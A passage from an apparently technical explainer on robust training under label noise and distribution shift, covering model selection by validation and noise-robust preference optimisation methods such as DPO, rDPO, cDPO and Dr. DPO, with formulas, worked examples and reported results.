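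Clean validation losses were a poor guide partly because they were close together. In one run, the tilt alone had a lower validation loss than Wasserstein DRO alone (0.179 against 0.188) but a higher error on corrupted images (24.7% against 20.8%). The combination with the lowest loss, 0.176, had a low error of 16.7%, but its loss was only about 0.003 below the tilt's. Elsewhere, the researchers required a difference of 0.01 in validation loss before they counted it as an effect.

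Clean images were more useful for setting the strength of each method once the methods had been chosen. With all five methods on and their settings chosen on clean data, the error over five seeds was 16.2%, compared with 24.6% for ERM.

### How much the study shows about stances

These results are mainly about methods rather than stances, because the timing rule had already fixed every stance except the tilt's and excluded optimistic input changes and the pessimistic label loss from the tests. The 32 combinations also used neutral label smoothing, and the main results had no added label noise, so there were few label errors for an optimistic objective to correct.

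In all 16 combinations that included the tilt, a pessimistic version had the lowest clean validation loss. This doesn't show that validation would lead to a good choice when many labels are wrong, or that the same stance is best after a shift.

Hanselle and colleagues had also limited the search in advance by using in-distribution validation data, with and without label noise, to set the range of strengths for each method. Every range ended up at the weak end of what they had tried. They could therefore use the corrupted validation images to choose only among fairly weak settings, and stronger ones might have done better under the shift.

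Training time can also distort such comparisons. In a pilot study with 25% label noise, Mixup's advantage over ERM was 1.8 points after 60 passes through the data and 7.2 after 180. With the length of each run chosen on validation data, the advantage was 1.9 points, so most of the larger gain came from training ERM for too long. Short trials don't solve this, because the ranking of methods after 20 passes was nearly the reverse of the ranking after 180.

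### What extra information would help

A small relabelled sample is enough to estimate the noise rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong, carefully relabelling 400 random examples gives the rate to within about four percentage points, which helps the trainer decide how much to trim. If the sample also shows which classes annotators confuse, the trainer can use it to estimate the noise matrix and correct the validation loss.

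A small clean set lets the trainer compare stances directly, but a random one may have too few examples from the groups that matter. A thousand random images from the Waterbirds training set would include only about 12 waterbirds on land, so the trainer should include more examples from rare groups.

Unlabelled data from the new setting can help if only the distribution of inputs has changed. As *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recounts, Sugiyama and colleagues proposed weighting each validation loss by how much more common its input is in the new setting:

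$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{train}}(x_i)}\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

If the inputs identify the households that need ten units, and their share will rise from 20% to 40%, those households each get a weight of 2 and the others get 0.75. The weighted losses are 28 for the estimate 2 and 25 for the estimate 5, so validation now chooses the pessimistic estimate. But the weights don't correct wrong labels, and can give them more influence. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses unlabelled images differently, ranking models by an estimate of how badly they mix up the classes in the new data.

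Validating on several shifted environments gives more information than validating on one, but the trainer still has to choose a stance. Suppose one model has errors of 10%, 10%, 10% and 30% in four validation environments, and another has 17% in each. The first has the lower average error and the second has the lower maximum, so the trainer has to decide which matters more.

A sensitivity check can show how much depends on that decision. For the five records, the pessimistic estimate beats ERM's only if the share of 10s in deployment rises above 35%, and the optimistic estimate is best only if that share is below 10%. The recorded share is 20%, so if the recorded zeros are correct and there is no shift, the optimistic estimate is best only when more than half of the recorded 10s are errors. Checking a few dozen recorded 10s would usually show whether that many are wrong.

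## Noisy and shifting preference data in language-model training

Language models often learn from annotators' choices between two answers to the same prompt, and this training is subject to both label noise and distribution shift. *PORT* (2026) cites studies that found errors in 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets. A trainer therefore has reason to use a best-case objective for label noise and a worst-case objective for shifts in future users.

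### From comparisons to a language model

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives each answer a score $r$, called its reward. It assumes that an annotator prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\Pr(a\succ b)=\sigma(r_a-r_b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and when the rewards differ by 2.2, the answer with the higher reward has a 90% chance. A reward model is a network that learns these rewards from the recorded choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers with high rewards and penalize it for moving too far from a reference model.

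Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, skips the reward model. For any reward function, the ideal language model $\pi$ under this penalty satisfies $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. That term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. If the annotator chose $y_w$ over $y_l$, the model's implied probability of this choice is

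$$p=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Big).$$

DPO minimises the average of $-\log p$, so it is ERM on comparisons.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, people sometimes choose the answer with the lower reward. In a simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn from this model differed from the noiseless ones. The differing labels help show how close the two answers are in reward, so they aren't errors under the model. A best-case learner that removes them will overstate how strongly people prefer one answer.

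### Correcting for flipped choices

Suppose each recorded choice is the reverse of the true one with a known probability $\varepsilon$ below a half. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the noise-matrix correction for two classes. Let $L$ be the DPO loss for one choice and $L'$ the loss for the opposite choice. Inverting the matrix, which has $1-\varepsilon$ on its diagonal and $\varepsilon$ elsewhere, gives the corrected loss

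$$\tilde L=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Chowdhury and colleagues call the method robust DPO, or rDPO. An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), is label smoothing. It minimises $(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L'$, adding the $L'$ term that rDPO subtracts. If people truly prefer an answer 90% of the time and 20% of the labels are flipped, the recorded labels favour it 74% of the time. With enough data, DPO learns 74% and rDPO recovers 90%, but cDPO learns 64%, which is further from the true rate than DPO's estimate.

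In Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, rDPO's correction for flipped labels requires about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped and 25 times when 40% are.

The methods also differ in how hard they push the model towards a recorded choice. Differentiating the losses gives a weight of $1-p$ for DPO, $1-p-\varepsilon$ for cDPO and $1-p+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for rDPO. A negative weight pushes the model away from the recorded choice. The table shows the weights for a batch of three comparisons, with $\varepsilon=0.2$ for cDPO and rDPO.

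| Method | Model gives the recorded choice 1% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| cDPO | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| rDPO | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Likelihood of the noisy label | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Dr. DPO, default setting | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case tilt, $t=1$ | 2.88 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

rDPO gives the disputed pair in the first column more weight than DPO does, although that pair is probably flipped. It adds the same amount to every pair's weight, and over many similar pairs the extra push from correct labels outweighs the extra push from flipped ones. As in the clinic example, the corrected loss on a single pair can also fall without limit.

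The fourth row shows the safer variant of the correction, which applies the flip rate to the model's prediction and minimises $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)]$. Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average over flips differs from the DPO loss. But with enough data and a flexible model, minimising it leads to the same 90% preference as rDPO. It also gives almost no weight to the disputed pair, which has a 96% chance of being flipped if the model is right. So two average-case corrections for the same noise rate can have opposite effects on how much a suspicious label counts.

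### Dr. DPO is optimistic

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present Dr. DPO as a form of DRO that optimises against worst-case pairs. But where DRO looks for the distribution with the largest expected loss, Dr. DPO looks for the one with the largest expected log-likelihood. That is the distribution with the smallest expected loss, so the objective is a best case over a Kullback–Leibler ball. The resulting loss is

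$$-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i^{1/\beta'}\Big).$$

The Dr. DPO loss is the exponential tilt with $t=-1/\beta'$. It multiplies each pair's DPO weight by a factor proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}$, which lowers the weight of pairs whose labelled preference has low probability under the model. At the default $\beta'=1$, minimising this loss means maximising the average $p$, so Dr. DPO has the same minimisers as mean absolute error. For larger $\beta'$, it has the same minimisers as generalised cross-entropy with $q=1/\beta'$.

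Wu and colleagues' example confirms this. A correct pair has a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair −1.0, and with $\beta'=0.1$ their weights are about 2.0 and 0.0. A worst-case adversary would instead put nearly all the weight on the flipped pair. The paper also states an upper bound on the loss under distributions in the ball. In large samples, this bound can't hold for every distribution in the ball, because the ball includes the training distribution. If half the training pairs are like the correct one and half like the flipped one, the average loss is 0.55, but the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17.

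The name Dr. DPO has caused some confusion. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, still describe the method as a hedge against worst-case noise.

Tests of Dr. DPO have produced conflicting results. In *CompassDPO* (2026), it was the strongest existing method on safety comparisons with up to 30% of labels flipped, though the paper's own method did better. Results were much weaker in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), where, with 30% of labels flipped, answers from the Dr. DPO model won only 34% of comparisons with answers from a DPO model trained on the original labels. This was a single run on 80 prompts, but the small number of prompts alone cannot explain such a large shortfall.

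In their original test, Wu and colleagues trained Dr. DPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF). With 40% of the training labels flipped, it predicted 58.8% of held-out preferences correctly, compared with 57.1% for rDPO and 55.2% for DPO. Its win rate against the dataset's chosen answers, judged by GPT-4, was 56.7% without added flips and 61.7% with 40% flips. Random flips are very unlikely to improve training that much, so small differences in these win rates mean little.

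### Judging each comparison separately

Newer methods try to work out which labels are wrong. Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, works as follows:

1. Compute the reward difference that the model implies for each recorded choice, and standardise it using running averages.
2. Turn it into weights for three explanations: the label is correct, it is flipped, or the answers are about equally good.
3. Mix the DPO loss, the reversed DPO loss and a loss that discourages a strong preference either way, using these weights.
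4. Blend the result with ordinary DPO, with no correction early in training and more correction for clear cases later.

Reversing a label keeps information that trimming would discard. In Cho and colleagues' tests, removing the reversal step lowered the average win rate over four sets of prompts from 59.0% to 51.6%. Correcting labels from the start, without the safeguards in step 4, lowered it to 48.9%, probably because the model's early preferences are unreliable.

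Luo and colleagues give each comparison a reliability $w$, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes $wp+(1-w)(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability under ordinary DPO. A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the comparison uninformative, and 0 reverses the label. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly estimates the probability that each pair's label was flipped, and the gradient reverses when that probability exceeds 50%.

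Luo and colleagues tested their method, RW-DPO, by fine-tuning a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, with some labels flipped at random. They then used a separate reward model to compare the fine-tuned model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds. Both rDPO and cDPO used the true flip rate.

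| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

rDPO recovered part of the loss, while cDPO did worse than doing nothing, as the 64% in the earlier example would suggest. The two methods that judge each pair did best, and their win rates didn't fall as the noise increased.

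Finding the flipped labels probably explains only part of this success. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than random corrections would have. With 30% of the labels flipped, 51% of RW-DPO's correction fell on flipped pairs, yet its win rate was about the same as PLC-DPO's. Both methods also beat DPO when the researchers had flipped no labels. They may be limiting a harmful effect of DPO training that has little to do with label errors, or they may be correcting errors that were already in the data.

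A single annotation also gives limited evidence of whether its label was flipped. Luo and colleagues show that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely beforehand, even someone who knew the true rewards would misjudge whether a label was flipped in a fraction $1/(1+e^{|d|})$ of cases, where $d$ is the reward difference. For a pair that people judge the same way 80% of the time, the error rate is 20%. Recovering every flip among 20,000 comparisons would require reward differences of about 10, which means nearly unanimous preferences.

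Systematic mistakes are even harder to find, as with the document labels in RVL-CDIP. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests one such case by flipping labels according to length, so that shorter answers seem better. Its method gives less weight to pairs with a large gap. It was more accurate than other noise-robust methods with both these flips and random ones. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail if the trained model and the reference model share a systematic error.

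### Preparing for different users and prompts

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses shifting preferences. Ordinary DPO learns the wrong preference if most annotators prefer one kind of answer and most later users prefer another. The paper instead minimises the worst DPO loss over a set of preference models around the training data. *TPO* (2026) separates changes in the mix of user groups, in the prompts, and in what people prefer for a given prompt.

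The last row of the table of weights shows the danger of doing this without groups. A worst-case tilt gives the disputed pair almost three times its DPO weight, so a few flipped labels can dominate training. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the prompts and answers fixed and allows only the preference probabilities to change, which makes the method less conservative. Suppose an adversary may lower the probability of the recorded choice from 100% to 80%. If the model ranks the recorded answer higher, the worst case is 80%, and the loss is the same as cDPO's. If the model ranks it lower, the worst case is to keep the probability at 100%, so the method neither amplifies nor discounts the disputed label.

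If the trainer knows which group each annotator belongs to, the objective in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) allows a compromise between the average and the worst group:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_gL_g+\chi\max_gL_g.$$

Here $L_g$ is the DPO loss on group $g$, $\mu_g$ is the group's weight, and $\chi$ ranges from 0 (the average) to 1 (the worst group). *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* describes a related method that infers several reward models from the comparisons, then trains the language model for the worst case among them. The method needs no group labels, but the groups it infers may reflect shared mistakes instead of shared preferences.

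### From helpfulness to harmlessness

Hanselle and colleagues trained a reward model on 30,331 helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and tested it on harmlessness comparisons from the same dataset. The reward model was a small network on top of a frozen network that turns each conversation into 1,024 numbers. With ERM, the error was 49.0%. The table shows the error when they used validation data to choose the method and its settings.

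| Validation data | Selected single method | Selected combination |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 48.0% | 47.4% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 38.6% | 32.1% |

As in the tests on corrupted images, having the right validation data mattered far more than having more methods to choose from. Validation on helpfulness wasn't enough to identify a good method because none of the methods noticeably improved the loss on helpfulness comparisons. It was still useful for setting the strength of a method chosen in advance, as the 38.8% error reported earlier for input noise shows.

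The 32.1% is better read as an upper limit on what selection could achieve than as a realistic target, because Hanselle and colleagues selected on half of the 42,211 harmlessness comparisons. A trainer with 21,000 labels from the new task would do better to train on them. A few hundred labels would be enough to tell a 39% error from a 49% error, but not to choose reliably between many similar combinations.

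The frozen network had also been trained on HH-RLHF, among other data, so only the small network on top faced a real shift. This might explain why input noise worked so well. The search allowed noise up to about six times the typical distance between two examples, which could force the small network to rely on the strongest patterns in the frozen features. If those patterns already reflected judgments of harmlessness, the noise helped the small network use them. A frozen network that wasn't trained on comparisons like those in HH-RLHF might not give the same improvement.

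The test also changes what counts as a good answer. Clear instructions for something dangerous may be preferred when answers are judged on helpfulness but not when they are judged on harmlessness. Caution about inputs can't determine which standard a model should apply, so the trainer has to specify it. The experiment also provides little evidence about optimism versus pessimism, since three of the five selected configurations with an exponential tilt used the optimistic version and two used the pessimistic one.

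### Mistakes or different values?

The methods that correct or discount labels assume that a disputed choice is probably a mistake. Suppose instead that 80% of annotators choose short answers 90% of the time, while the other 20% choose long answers 90% of the time. Short answers then win 74% of the comparisons. We would see the same figure if everyone preferred short answers 90% of the time and 20% of the labels were flipped.

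| Method | Predicted preference for short answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74% |
| rDPO with a 20% flip rate | 90% |
| Dropping the worst-fitting fifth | 92.5% |
| Worst group | 50% |

In the first story, rDPO reproduces the majority's preference and treats the minority's share of the labels as the error rate. Trimming favors the majority slightly more. Worst-group training gives both groups equal weight despite their different sizes, so the model favors neither short nor long answers.

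The average objective isn't neutral here either. With $\beta=0.1$, a 74% preference for short answers multiplies the odds of a short answer over a long one by about 35,000 compared with the reference model. The trained model would almost never give a long answer, although a fifth of annotators want one. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence of the same problem, with preference training rewarding decisive choices equally whether or not annotators agree.

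Collecting more anonymous labels can't show whether disagreement comes from a real minority preference or from random flips, but recording who made each choice can. If the minority is real, about 99% of its members will choose the long answer in at least seven of ten comparisons. If everyone has the same preference and the disagreement comes from random flips, fewer than 1% of annotators will do so. This method doesn't work with only a few labels per item. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hateful and offensive posts, had three annotators per post and could not separate different standards from one person's misreading.

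An annotator may also have no stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often form a preference on the spot, influenced by the wording and context of the question. Asking the same person again in different words would help detect this. Personalising a model to such answers would make little sense.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose preserving disagreement among annotators. They learn several reward functions, and the share that prefers an answer should match the share of annotators who do. If a quarter of annotators favour long answers, about a quarter of the reward functions would too. This preserves a real minority view, but the method doesn't use annotators' identities, so it would preserve random errors in the same way.

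Even when a disagreement clearly reflects values, the trainer must decide how much each view should count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that treats this as a moral choice rather than a technical step. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws. It accepts the case against a single average preference but would still rule out many preferences that people have. Some such limits seem necessary, for example on answers that help someone hurt others. A trainer who wants limits should write them into the annotators' instructions, where others can see and dispute them, instead of hiding them in an assumed flip rate.
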